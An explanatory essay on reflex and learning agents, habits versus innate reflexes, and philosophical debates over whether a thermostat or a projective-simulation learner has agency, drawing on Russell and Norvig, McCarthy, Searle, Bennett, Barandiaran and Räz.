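# Reflex agents and learning agents: whether rigid behaviour excludes agency, and how a learned habit differs from an innate reflex

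## What are a reflex, a reflex agent, a learning agent and a habit?

A reflex agent is a system that responds to its current input by fixed rules, as a thermostat does when it switches on the heater in a cold room. A learning agent is a system whose rules for responding change with the results of its past behaviour. Both terms come from artificial intelligence, but they bear on an older philosophical dispute about agency, the capacity to do things that one can credit to the system itself. Agency in this sense requires neither conscious reasons nor moral responsibility. Behaviour is rigid when a system gives the same response to the same kind of situation every time, even where another response would serve better. Such a system can seem merely to react, which is a reason to doubt that it has agency. Learning complicates this doubt, because what people and animals learn often becomes habit,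 and a habit can be very rigid.

### The knee-jerk, step by step

The knee jerk is a familiar reflex. A doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap with a small hammer, which slightly stretches the quadriceps, the large muscle at the front of the thigh. Stretch sensors inside the muscle respond, and a sensory nerve cell carries their signal into the spinal cord, where the cell connects directly to a motor nerve cell. The motor cell runs back to the quadriceps and makes it contract, so the lower leg kicks. A side branch of the sensory cell quiets the nerves of the hamstring, the opposing muscle, which relaxes and lets the leg swing.

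The path from sensor to quadriceps crosses a single synapse, or junction between nerve cells. The reflex needs no input from the brain, and Singh (2024) adds in *Spinal Reflexes* that nobody can stop the kick by concentrating. The reflex is also very fast. *Biceps femoris late latency responses and the “notching sign” in spasticity* reports that in healthy volunteers the muscle responded about 18 milliseconds after the tap and the joint began to move after about 51.

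In 1900 the physiologist Jacques Loeb defined a reflex as the passage of a signal from the stimulated part of the body to the central nervous system and back out to the muscles. *Reflex theory, cautionary tale* (Chirimuuta, 2021) traces how Ivan Pavlov then distinguished unconditioned reflexes, which exist from birth, from conditioned reflexes, which are learned. For example, a dog can learn to salivate at the ticking of a metronome that has been paired with food. "Reflex" on its own usually means the innate kind, in which a stimulus triggers a quick response through a fixed pathway, without any choice.

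### The textbook classes of agent

Engineers use the word "agent" much more loosely than philosophers do. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, defines an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as motors or a display. Russell and Norvig intend this definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. A pocket calculator fits the definition, though calling it an agent would hardly help anyone understand it. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of another AI textbook, counts even a simple thermostat as an agent. Because engineers use the word so loosely, calling a thermostat an agent doesn't show whether it has agency.

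A mapping from inputs to outputs, or to the probabilities of outputs, can describe what any such system does. AI researchers often call this mapping a policy. Russell and Norvig use the term agent function for a mapping that takes the whole history of inputs into account. In principle a designer could write the mapping as a table, but a table for chess would need at least 10<sup>150</sup> entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Designers write compact programs instead, and Russell and Norvig classify these by what they contain.

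A *simple reflex agent* uses only its current input. Its program consists of condition-action rules, such as "if the car in front is braking, brake". It keeps no record of the past, so it can get stuck repeating an action that has no effect. Russell and Norvig describe a robot vacuum cleaner that works on two adjoining squares and can detect dirt but not which square it is on. If its rule for a clean floor is "move left" and it starts on a clean left-hand square, it will keep trying to move left forever.

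A *model-based reflex agent* also keeps an internal record of what it cannot currently sense. It updates this record using a model of how the world changes and what its own actions do. For example, an automated taxi can compare the current camera image with the previous one to tell when a pair of red lights has just come on. The agent still chooses its actions by condition-action rules.

A *goal-based agent's* program also describes the situations it should bring about. At a junction, the taxi's program works out where each turn would lead and chooses between left and right according to the passenger's destination. A *utility-based agent* also gives every outcome a score, so it can weigh speed against safety. When outcomes are uncertain, it multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total.

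The *learning agent* is no fifth step on this ladder, since a designer can add learning to any of the four. Russell and Norvig divide it into four components:

- The performance element selects actions, and may be any of the designs above.
- The critic compares the results with a fixed standard.
- The learning element uses that feedback to change the performance element.
- The problem generator proposes actions that look inferior at present but may yield new information.

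In their example, the taxi swerves left across three lanes, the critic detects other drivers swearing, and the learning element adds a rule against the manoeuvre. A simple reflex agent with a critic and a learning element would still respond to each input by rule, but its rules would change over time.

### A thermostat with its heater wired backwards

A thermostat's whole policy fits into three lines:

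- below 19 degrees, send "on";
- from 19 to 21 degrees, send nothing;
- above 21 degrees, send "off".

The heater stays in its last state until a new signal arrives. On a cold morning the room is at 17 degrees, the thermostat sends "on", and the temperature climbs through 19 and 20 until it passes 21. The thermostat then sends "off", the room cools, and the cycle starts again just below 19. The thermostat is a simple reflex agent because each signal depends only on the present temperature.

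Suppose an electrician has crossed the wires, so that "on" turns the heater off and "off" turns it on. At 18 degrees the thermostat sends "on" and the heater stops. The room cools to 17 degrees, and the thermostat sends "on" again. The rule stays the same even when a signal makes matters worse, so the room keeps cooling towards the outdoor temperature. If the room starts at 22 degrees, it gets hotter instead, because the thermostat keeps sending "off" while the heater runs at full power. The fault continues until someone swaps the wires or rewrites the rule.

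A goal-based controller would store the target temperature separately from the information that "on" warms the room. If that information were false, correcting it once would fix every choice that depends on it. Russell and Norvig make the same point about a taxi in the rain, where a goal-based design needs one update about how well the brakes work and a reflex design needs many new rules. But if nobody corrects the false information, the goal-based controller leaves the room just as cold.

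A learning controller could make the correction itself. Its critic would compare the temperature after each signal with the band from 19 to 21 degrees, and its learning element would adjust the rule when "on" kept failing. To learn that "off" works better, the controller would have to try sending "off" in a cold room. The existing rule never does this, so the problem generator would suggest the trial.

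### Where a rule came from and whether it can still change

People also have condition-action rules. In Russell and Norvig's examples, drivers brake when they see brake lights, and people blink when something approaches the eye. Braking is learned and blinking is innate, but both responses are quick and happen without deliberation. Discussions of "reflexes" and "learning" often confuse where a rule came from with whether it can change.

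A habit is a response acquired by repetition that a familiar situation triggers without a fresh decision. Psychologists usually contrast it with goal-directed action, which depends on what result the agent expects and how much it currently wants that result. They tell the two apart with a test called outcome devaluation, which Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues describe in *Bad habits–good goals?* (2024). An animal first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unwanted, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill away from the lever, and give it the lever again. The pressing was goal-directed if the animal now presses less, and a habit if it presses as much as before. Giannone and colleagues place real responses on a continuum between the two, so the test indicates how habitual a response is more than it sorts responses into two kinds.

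They also distinguish habits from skills. Learning a skill improves how someone performs a movement, and it takes conscious effort to begin and refine. "Habit" refers to which stimuli trigger the movement. Changing gear involves both, because a driver first learns how to do it and later does it without thinking.

The two questions, about origin and about change, give four combinations.

| | Changes little with further experience | Still adjusts with experience |
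|---|---|---|
| **Built in** | The knee-jerk | The reflex that turns the eyes against the movement of the head |
| **Acquired** | An ingrained habit, such as reaching for the clutch in an automatic car | A skill in the making, such as a beginner's swimming stroke |

The vestibulo-ocular reflex keeps vision steady while the head moves. When the head turns right, the eyes turn left at the same speed, so the image stays still on the retina. According to *Vestibular and Multi-Sensory Influences Upon Self-Motion Perception*, the signal passes through only three nerve cells and takes 5 to 6 milliseconds. People don't have to learn this reflex, but experience recalibrates it. Magnifying lenses make the image shift further for the same head turn, and the wearer's eyes come to turn faster to compensate. The review *Vestibular compensation* describes an experiment in which volunteers followed a laser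 dot that moved in the opposite direction to their head, at a gradually increasing speed. After 15 minutes, the reflex was measurably stronger.

Grundmann, Arndt and colleagues (2025), in *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning*, give an everyday example of learned behaviour. Drivers who switch from a manual to an automatic car for the first time find that the old associations persist although the car has changed. Müller and Briegel (2018), in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, use the example of a swimming lesson, in which a trainer comments on how the learner moves and the learner's movements change in response.

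The columns of the table differ only in degree, since even the knee-jerk varies with circumstances and can probably be changed by training. The brain adjusts the sensitivity of the stretch sensors, and *Clinical Methods* (1990), a handbook for doctors, recommends bringing out a weak response by distracting the patient or having them hook the fingers of both hands together and pull. Chirimuuta recounts that in 1934 the neurologist Kurt Goldstein cited the effects of posture and attention to dispute the idea that reflexes are constant building blocks of behaviour. A fixed rule could still produce such variation if it had other inputs besides the hammer tap. The effects of training are harder to reconcile with a fixed rule. In *Self-modulation of rectus femoris reflex excitability in humans*, seven people practised weakening a closely related reflex in one of the quadriceps muscles over 24 sessions,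 and its size fell by 44% on average. The group was small, but the result suggests that the knee-jerk belongs in the left-hand column only because changing it is slow and takes special training.

### Causing, doing, doing freely and being responsible

Müller and Briegel distinguish three cases in which someone steps on your toes on a bus. In the first, another passenger pushed the person, who stumbled and could not help it. The person's foot caused your pain, but stepping on your toes was not something the person did. In the second, the person was absent-minded and did not mean to step on you, but they controlled the movement and could have avoided it. In the third, the person did it on purpose, either to hurt you or to alert you to a pickpocket, and deserves blame or praise. Passengers make these distinctions without any theory, and the apology they expect depends on which case it was.

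The example distinguishes causing something from doing it, and doing it from being morally responsible for it. It does not distinguish doing something from doing it freely, since Müller and Briegel count the absent-minded step as a free action. They leave open whether there are any unfree actions. Coerced actions are the usual candidates. If a thief with a knife forces a passenger to step on your toes, the passenger does step on them, but many people would hesitate to say that the passenger did so freely. A free action is one that was up to the agent, and theories differ on whether this means that the agent could have done otherwise at that moment.

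Some philosophers look instead for reasons-responsiveness. A decision process is reasons-responsive if it would have produced different behaviour had there been a good reason to. A shout of "mind my foot" might have stopped the absent-minded passenger, but it could not have stopped the one who was already falling.

An agent can do something without being morally responsible for it. Müller and Briegel compare a cat that sheds hair on the carpet with a cat that sits down on a keyboard. The owner brushes the first cat and tries to teach the second to behave better, which amounts to treating only the sitting as something the cat does. Nobody morally blames either cat.

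A person may also be responsible for an act because an earlier free choice of theirs led to it. Grounding responsibility in this way is called tracing. For example, a cough during a concert is a reflex and, taken by itself, not open to blame, but the person who coughs may have known about their cold before they bought the ticket. Müller and Briegel take no position on whether an annoyed listener is right to feel indignant, since a lot depends on the details.

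Once these notions are distinguished, the suspicion that rigid behaviour excludes agency raises several separate questions. Does a thermostat do anything, or does it only cause the room to warm up? Must a system learn before it can act, and is learning enough? Does unlearned, inflexible behaviour show that an animal is not an agent? How does practice make flexible behaviour rigid, and does the resulting habit differ from an innate reflex in anything except its history? Is reaching for a missing clutch something the driver does, and can an action be free when habit leaves only one option? Has a trained AI system become a reflex agent if its rules no longer change, however much learning went into it?

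## Is a thermostat an agent?

Philosophers and engineers often discuss the thermostat because nobody disputes how it works. People who understand the device but disagree about whether it is an agent must therefore disagree about what agency requires. Much of the debate concerns whether a thermostat has goals and beliefs, which matters because, on a common view, a system acts when it does what it believes will bring about what it wants.

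### Purpose as negative feedback

One argument that a thermostat is an agent grew out of a wartime engineering problem. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering recounts how the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that narrows the gap between the present state and a goal. Wiener and Bigelow then worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to develop a classification of behaviour that covers both machines and living things.

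In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a ball. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as heading for some final state. They admit that "can interpret" is vague, and tie purpose to negative feedback, in which signals about the remaining error correct the output. A target-seeking torpedo works this way, but a clock does not, because its hands move in an orderly way without heading for any final position.

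They also found a parallel between machines and people. If a machine with feedback overshoots its target and then overcorrects, it swings more and more widely. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, do much the same when they lift a glass of water, and the swings grow as the glass nears the mouth.

Rosenblueth and colleagues do not discuss thermostats, but a correctly wired heating system fits their account well, because each signal reduces the error in the room's temperature. Crossing the wires turns this negative feedback into positive feedback, so the system no longer has a purpose in their sense, although the thermostat's rule is the same. The purpose therefore belongs to the whole loop of thermostat, heater and room. The thermostat itself doesn't count as active with respect to heat, since it only controls energy that the heater supplies.

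### Three beliefs and a goal

McCarthy (1979), a computer scientist, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that a thermostat can have beliefs. By his two tests, ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* ascribes only three possible beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. The thermostat's one goal is that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about whether the heating is on or about its own beliefs. McCarthy considers these ascriptions legitimate because the beliefs are consistent, come from observation and lead to behaviour that serves the goal. He grants that nobody needs the ascriptions to understand a single thermostat. They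 are a little more useful for understanding thermostats in general, since different models measure temperature in different ways but all fit the same three beliefs.

McCarthy gave an example from his own house, where the upstairs rooms were too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. The cause was instead a stuck valve, so a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't". Describing the system in terms of beliefs and attempts gave him a short list of faults to check.

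The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed a general method of this kind in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He later named it the intentional stance, where "intentional" refers to states such as beliefs and desires and does not mean "deliberate". *Précis of the intentional stance* (1988) describes the method as ascribing beliefs and desires to a system, then predicting that it will do whatever would be rational given them. Any system whose behaviour this method predicts and explains counts as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". The philosopher Jonathan Bennett applies the method to a thermostat in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. On this method, the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees Fahrenheit, wanted the room to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would achieve this.

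### Searle's objection and McCarthy's reply

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) rejects any theory that implies McCarthy's view, because he thinks the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He says he is asserting this without argument, though he adds some considerations in its favour. Human beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and he thinks a "hunk of metal on the wall" is not even a candidate for having them. If thermostats did have beliefs, minds would be everywhere, and a theory of mind could not explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers. Searle thinks people attribute beliefs to thermostats metaphorically, extending their own beliefs and goals to tools because tools serve human purposes.

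In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy replied that he had never meant to ascribe beliefs to all machines. He would do so only when it is the best way to express what someone knows about a system. For example, an adult might tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. Even without knowing anything about switches, the child can then predict that the furnace will shut off. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1, which the number system includes even though nobody needs it to deal with an empty collection or a single object.

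This reply addresses the worry that minds would be everywhere, but not another of Searle's objections. Searle holds that the difference between the mental and the non-mental must lie in the systems themselves, because otherwise anyone could choose to treat hurricanes as mental and people as non-mental. McCarthy's criterion depends instead on what the speaker knows, since the child needs the language of belief to predict the furnace and a heating engineer with the same thermostat does not.

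### Bennett's unity condition

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett offers a test that does not depend on what anyone knows. He considers a thermostat that closes its switch at 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens it at 70 (about 19 and 21 degrees Celsius). That rule covers all the behaviour one could explain by saying that the thermostat does what it can to keep the room near 68, and we can explain the rule by a single physical mechanism, without mentioning a goal. In such cases, Bennett argues, the explanation in terms of goals is false as well as unnecessary.

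His unity condition states when such an explanation is true. A single explanation must cover some class of the system's behaviour, namely that the system did each thing because it thought this was the way to get a certain kind of result. No single mechanistic generalisation may cover the same class. An animal looking for food can meet the condition. It runs, digs, climbs or keeps still, in response to many different sights, smells and sounds. Little about these episodes physically distinguishes them as a group from behaviour unrelated to food, but each time the animal had evidence that the movement would get it food. The explanation also supports predictions that would be hard to make from physiology, such as that the animal will go after a particular rabbit somehow.

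Bennett counts a generalisation as mechanistic if all the inputs are of one sensory kind and all the outputs are of one kind of movement, allowing for a few adjustable quantities. A chameleon that catches flies with its tongue looks as if it has a goal. Bennett expects that thoughtful people would stop describing it that way if a simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's direction turned out to control every strike. He treats this as a matter of degree, with a single mechanism at one end and thousands at the other.

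The philosopher Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that a creature could lose its beliefs when scientists discovered the mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett answers that his condition depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows about it. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, under this condition, a creature with only one way of catching flies would have no real intentions. Bennett accepts this for a creature in which one kind of stimulus sets off one kind of movement, but says the creature could still have real intentions if many different cues led to the same movement.

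The variety that McCarthy found among thermostats does not help a thermostat meet the unity condition, which concerns the behaviour of one system at a time. A more elaborate heating controller might meet it if it could detect cold from a thermometer, frost on a window or a resident's complaint, and respond by starting the boiler, closing the shutters or calling a plumber. One computer program might run all of this, but the inputs would still not belong to a single physical kind, and neither would the outputs.

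Bennett's argument is the strongest reason so far to deny that a thermostat has beliefs and desires. It does not settle whether the thermostat is an agent, because a system without beliefs might still do things that we can credit to it.

### A definition of agency without beliefs

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde try to define agency without relying on beliefs or intentions. They give three conditions: an agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be an active source of what happens between the two, and regulate this activity according to a goal or norm. Their full definition also requires the regulation to be adaptive, which later writers list as a fourth condition.

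Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to define its own boundary. If an observer had to draw it, something else would have to draw the observer's boundary, and so on without end. A living cell meets this condition because it continually rebuilds itself, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. A clock does not, because its parts belong together as a clock only when people use them to tell the time. A thermostat fails for the same reason.

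**Source of its acts.** Supplying the energy can't be what makes a system the source of its acts. A gliding bird uses the energy of the wind, and Barandiaran and colleagues still regard its gliding as an action, whereas Rosenblueth and colleagues classed a soaring bird as passive. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it differ physically for only a split second. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for cases where the system changes the terms on which it and its environment affect each other. They write this as three equations:

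- d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)
- d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)
- Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions that shape how they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical, because the changes in the system and the environment each depend on the states of both. The third breaks the symmetry, because during some period *T* the system's own state changes some of the conditions, *p*. For example, the diver's muscles push off and end the contact with the ground, and from then on gravity determines the diver's motion.

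A thermostat arguably passes, since moving its switch changes the room from cooling to warming. But a modeller could treat the switch's position as an ordinary part of *S*, and then the third equation would have nothing to describe. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this is often the modeller's choice.

Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent's actions to serve a goal or norm that comes from within the system. A cell has such norms because it stops existing if certain conditions fail. A thermostat does not qualify, because the householder sets its temperature band and a cold room does it no harm. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient's own body, but they are not actions because they serve no norm of the patient's.

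The adaptive adjustment condition requires a system's adjustments to help maintain some of the processes that make it up. A bacterium that swims towards its food meets this condition, because the food keeps its chemistry running and its chemistry powers the swimming. A thermostat does not meet it, because its switching keeps the room warm but does nothing to sustain the thermostat.

On this definition, a bacterium is an agent and a thermostat is not. The thermostat fails because its goal comes from the householder and its switching does nothing to maintain the thermostat itself, not because its rule is rigid. A thermostat that could learn would also fail if both of those things were still true. A living system that has to regulate its interactions to survive is an agent on this account, but being alive may not be necessary for agency. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*,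 continues to defend an account of agency as organised autonomy that extends from protocells, very simple precursors of living cells, to human beings.

Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether reflexes count as agency. They require the agent as a whole to regulate its behaviour, and a reflex can help an organism while working independently of the rest of it.

### Changing the frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that all four conditions depend on choices the observer has to make first. They call a set of these choices a reference frame. It specifies where the system ends, which causes matter, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptive. The same thermostat can pass or fail every condition, depending on these choices.

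| Condition | The thermostat passes if the observer | The thermostat fails if the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | accepts any device that one can tell apart from its surroundings | requires the system to produce its own boundary |
| Source of its acts | includes the heater, which supplies the heat | includes only the box on the wall |
| Goal | accepts any state that feedback restores | accepts only goals that come from within the system |
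| Adaptive adjustment | counts any change in output | counts only a change in the rule |

Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. Whether a stick counts as part of the person holding it depends on what they are doing with it. One can redraw the thermostat's boundary in the same way. The box alone sends signals, while the box and heater together warm the room. If the boundary also takes in the householder, the system can choose its own temperature and repair crossed wires. For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on a causal definition of agents by Kenton and colleagues, whose results depend on which variables the causal model includes.

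An observer can find a goal to fit any system's behaviour. Even a broken thermostat stuck on a setting of 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". A rock's behaviour fits the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues connect this to a known result about inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a system's goals by asking what reward its behaviour would maximise. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, because no behaviour earns more than any other. An observer therefore cannot identify a system's goal from behaviour alone and needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

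The last row of the table applies to reflex agents. A thermostat adapts in one frame, because its output changes when the room cools, but not in another, because it always gives the same output for the same input. In the second frame, only a change to the rule itself, through learning or otherwise, would count as adaptation.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They show that an observer can choose among many frames, but not that all frames are equally good. Barandiaran and colleagues grant that observers can draw boundaries wherever they like, but propose choosing a boundary whose internal processes keep one another going. Adopting this criterion is itself a choice, as Abel and colleagues would point out. But once an observer has adopted it, whether a bacterium or a thermostat meets the criterion depends on how each one works.

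### Arbitrary, or relative to a question?

Agency could be relative to the purpose of an inquiry, just as motion is relative to a frame of reference. A passenger sitting on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and in motion relative to the track. Neither description is arbitrary, and anyone who specifies the frame can measure the speed.

Someone repairing a heating system may find it useful to attribute beliefs and goals to a thermostat, as McCarthy does. A biologist who wants to know which systems have something at stake in their own behaviour needs the stricter conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) are interested in the kind of agency that people show when they deliberate. They require an agent to model the world, compare the likely consequences of different actions and reliably choose the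 best. A thermostat does none of this, and they regard it as an agent only in a broad and metaphorical sense. They also accept that different fields may need different concepts of agency.

Some frames are poor for any question. Saying that a rock aims to convince people that it is a rock doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its weight and shape. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we could choose between frames by their predictive or explanatory power. Experiments also rule out some descriptions. If someone opens a window in winter, a working thermostat will start the heater once the room is cold enough, while the broken one will give the same output as before. The broken thermostat may still fit the goal of giving the setting 20, but it does not fit the goal of responding to the room's temperature.

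In *True Believers*, Dennett draws on two views of what it is for a person to have a particular belief. On one, whether the person has the belief is an objective matter, like whether they have a virus. On the other, it depends more on interpretation, like whether they have style or talent. In a passage from the essay that appears in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he imagines a Martian who tracks every physical detail of human affairs and an Earthling who predicts what people will do from their beliefs and desires. The Earthling's success would look like a miracle to anyone who lacked its method. Dennett concludes that the patterns in human behaviour are real, although one has to think in terms of beliefs and desires to see them.

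For a thermostat, the two methods hardly differ. An observer who knows the rule about 19 and 21 degrees can predict every signal, so attributing a goal to the thermostat adds little except convenience. This supports Bennett's view that the thermostat is at best a very poor case of goal-directed behaviour, but it doesn't make the choice of frame arbitrary.

### Feedback, breadth and revision

Much of the dispute over the thermostat is about whether feedback is enough for agency or whether a system also needs a broad range of behaviour or the ability to revise its own rule. A correctly wired heating system has feedback, which gives it a purpose by the standard of Rosenblueth and colleagues. But it lacks the breadth that Bennett requires, and it can't revise its rule. McCarthy imagined replacing his own heating controls with a system that would detect whether its attempts had succeeded, report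 failures and adapt to them. Such a system would come closer to meeting both of the stricter standards.

A system can revise its rules without having a wide range of behaviour, and vice versa. The learning controller described earlier could correct its rule for crossed wires, but with one thermometer and one switch its behaviour would still be too narrow to meet Bennett's standard. An animal with hundreds of built-in ways of finding food could meet that standard even if it never learned anything and each response was as fixed as the thermostat's. A fixed rule therefore excludes agency in itself only if an agent must be able to change its rules.

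## Must a system learn before it can be said to act?

In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2016) argues that a system has to learn before it can act, because otherwise its behaviour is not up to it. His notion of agency is a thin one that covers animals and machines as well as people. If he is right, neither a thermostat nor a newborn baby can act.

### From control to learning

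The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent must have control over what it does.
2. To have control, the agent must own the mechanism that produces its behaviour.
3. A system can come to own such a mechanism only by learning.

Räz takes the need for control for granted and uses ownership to spell out what control is. He builds on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who had argued that ownership depends on a person's history. What he sets out to defend is the claim that ownership comes from learning. People become agents some time after birth, he suggests, by pushing against the world and noticing how it pushes back. Their reasons for acting are their own because they have learned which behaviour succeeds. (The philosopher Fred Dretske also ties agency to learning, but he argues from how an inner state comes to cause movement because of what it indicates.)

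In people and animals, learning is slow and mostly hidden, so Räz works with a computer model whose learning anyone can inspect. For each feature of the model's behaviour, he asks who or what determined it. Features the designers set are up to the designers, so only the remaining features could be up to the model. He grants that some of his findings may be artefacts of the model's simplicity.

### A random walk through memory

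Projective simulation is a model whose memory is a network of clips, short fragments of experience such as seeing a red ball or kicking one (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2011, *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence*). An input activates one clip. The activation then hops at random from clip to clip until it reaches one that stands for an action, which the program performs.

Every connection between clips has a weight, *h*, which starts at 1. The chance of hopping along a connection is its weight divided by the sum of the weights of all connections leaving the same clip:

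*p* = *h* / (sum of the weights)

After each trial, the program updates every weight by the same rule:

new *h* = *h* − γ(*h* − 1) + λ

The forgetting rate γ, between 0 and 1, pulls each weight back towards 1. The reward λ is usually 1 for the connections that have just led to a successful action and 0 for all others.

Briegel and De las Cuevas test the model on the invasion game, in which an attacker and a defender face each other at a door in a wall. The attacker shows an arrow and then moves one door left or right, and the defender, which the program controls, has to move the same way to block it. At the start, the arrows mean nothing to the defender. Its network has only two arrow clips, each connected directly to the two moves, so the "walk" is a single step.

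On any one trial, this defender differs little from a simple reflex agent that rolls dice. Briegel and De las Cuevas similarly think one could largely model the behaviour of the sea slug *Aplysia* as a reflex agent whose program changes over time. They believe that more complex behaviour requires a memory that the agent can replay without moving. Another version of the defender does this in a small way. If the hop ends at a move that earned no reward last time, the defender hops once more before it moves, which raises a success rate of 2/3 to 8/9. Homeyer and Lini (2015), in *Projective Simulation and the Taxonomy of Agency*, regard this capacity for projecting possible actions as central to agency. Räz bases his argument on the plain version, which learns but does not project.

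### Nine rewards, then a reversal

With the forgetting rate set to zero, moving right in response to the right-pointing arrow blocks the attacker and adds 1 to that move's weight, while moving left fails and changes nothing.

| Rewards so far | Weight of moving right | Weight of moving left | Chance of moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10/11 |

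After *k* rewards, the chance of success is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2), so the next reward takes 1 + 1/(*k* + 1) trials on average. The first nine rewards therefore take an average of 9 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9) trials, or about 12.

Now the attacker reverses the code and shows the right-pointing arrow before it moves left. The defender's weights are still 10 for moving right and 1 for moving left, so its success rate drops to 1/11, far below a coin toss. To get back to even odds, it must earn nine rewards for moving left. After *k* of these rewards, the next takes an average of 1 + 10/(*k* + 1) trials, so all nine take about 37. Most of the delay comes early, because the defender can't learn from the correct move until it happens to make it. The first reward takes 11 trials on average, and the ninth takes about two.

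Even odds are still well below the old success rate of 10/11. To reach that rate again, the weight for moving left must rise to 100, which takes about 151 trials from the reversal. If the attacker then switches back, the same recovery takes about 1,456 trials, and with each further reversal it takes roughly ten times as long as the time before.

Makmal, Melnikov and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-learning within Projective Simulation*, found this exponential growth in a simulation where the attacker reversed the code whenever the defender's success reached 80%. When the attacker reversed it every 500 trials, the defender mastered one code and failed completely at the other, so its overall success approached that of random guessing. A learner that never forgets can therefore become very rigid, even though its learning rule keeps running.

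### What forgetting changes

*Projective simulation for classical learning agents* (Mautner, Makmal and colleagues, 2013) typically uses a forgetting rate of about 0.02. At that rate, the strength of an unrewarded connection loses half of its excess over 1 in about 34 trials. After a reversal, the previously rewarded connections weaken while the newly rewarded ones strengthen.

Forgetting also weakens lessons that are still correct. A rewarded weight stops growing once the average gain per trial equals the loss from forgetting, which limits the success rate. Mautner and colleagues derive an equation by which a defender that sees only one arrow levels off at a weight of about 50 and a success rate of about 98%. When the attacker shows two arrows in turn, each weight also fades while the other arrow is showing, which lowers the limit to about 96%. Without forgetting, the limit is 100%.

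Briegel and De las Cuevas plotted the average success rate of 1,000 defenders at each of several forgetting rates, with the attacker reversing the code at trial 250. The defenders that forgot least had the highest success rates before the reversal, but those that forgot faster recovered sooner after it. Räz describes one of these curves, which falls from over 90% to under 10% at the reversal and eventually climbs back to its earlier level. He also warns that "forgetting" is a metaphor for the setting of a parameter.

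### Three machines without control

Räz compares the learner with three rivals, none of which he accepts as even a rudimentary agent.

| Machine | Before the reversal | After the reversal | Reason for denying it agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired: always follows the arrow | Always right | Always wrong | The designers chose every response |
| Random: picks a move by chance and never learns | Right half the time | Right half the time | It is only a random generator |
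| Improved hard-wired: keeps a move that works and switches after a failure | At most one mistake per arrow | One mistake per arrow, then always right | The designers fixed its response to every possible history |

The improved hard-wired machine beats the learner easily, so success in the game does not decide the matter. The hard-wired machine recovers from the reversal after one mistake per arrow, while the learner needs dozens of trials. Its behaviour also depends on its past, so Räz concludes that such dependence is not enough for the kind of learning he has in mind. He calls this machine "nothing more than a database", in which the designers have stored an output for every sequence of events. He argues that in a real learner, contact with the environment must be able to change the function that produces the output.

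The learner meets this condition after several rounds of training. Its designers chose the arrows, the moves, the network and the starting weights, but not the weights of 10 and 1. Those weights are not random either, because they reflect which move earned rewards. Räz therefore considers them up to the learner and is willing to call its later outputs very rudimentary actions.

### Is the learner's rule any less built in?

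The learner also follows a rule that never changes. Without forgetting, one formula covers everything it does in response to one arrow:

chance of moving right = (1 + *R*) / (2 + *R* + *L*)

*R* and *L* are the numbers of rewards earned so far by moving right and moving left. The designers fixed this formula before the first trial. It assigns a probability to every possible history, just as the improved hard-wired machine's rule assigns a move, and given enough time a designer could store those probabilities in a database too.

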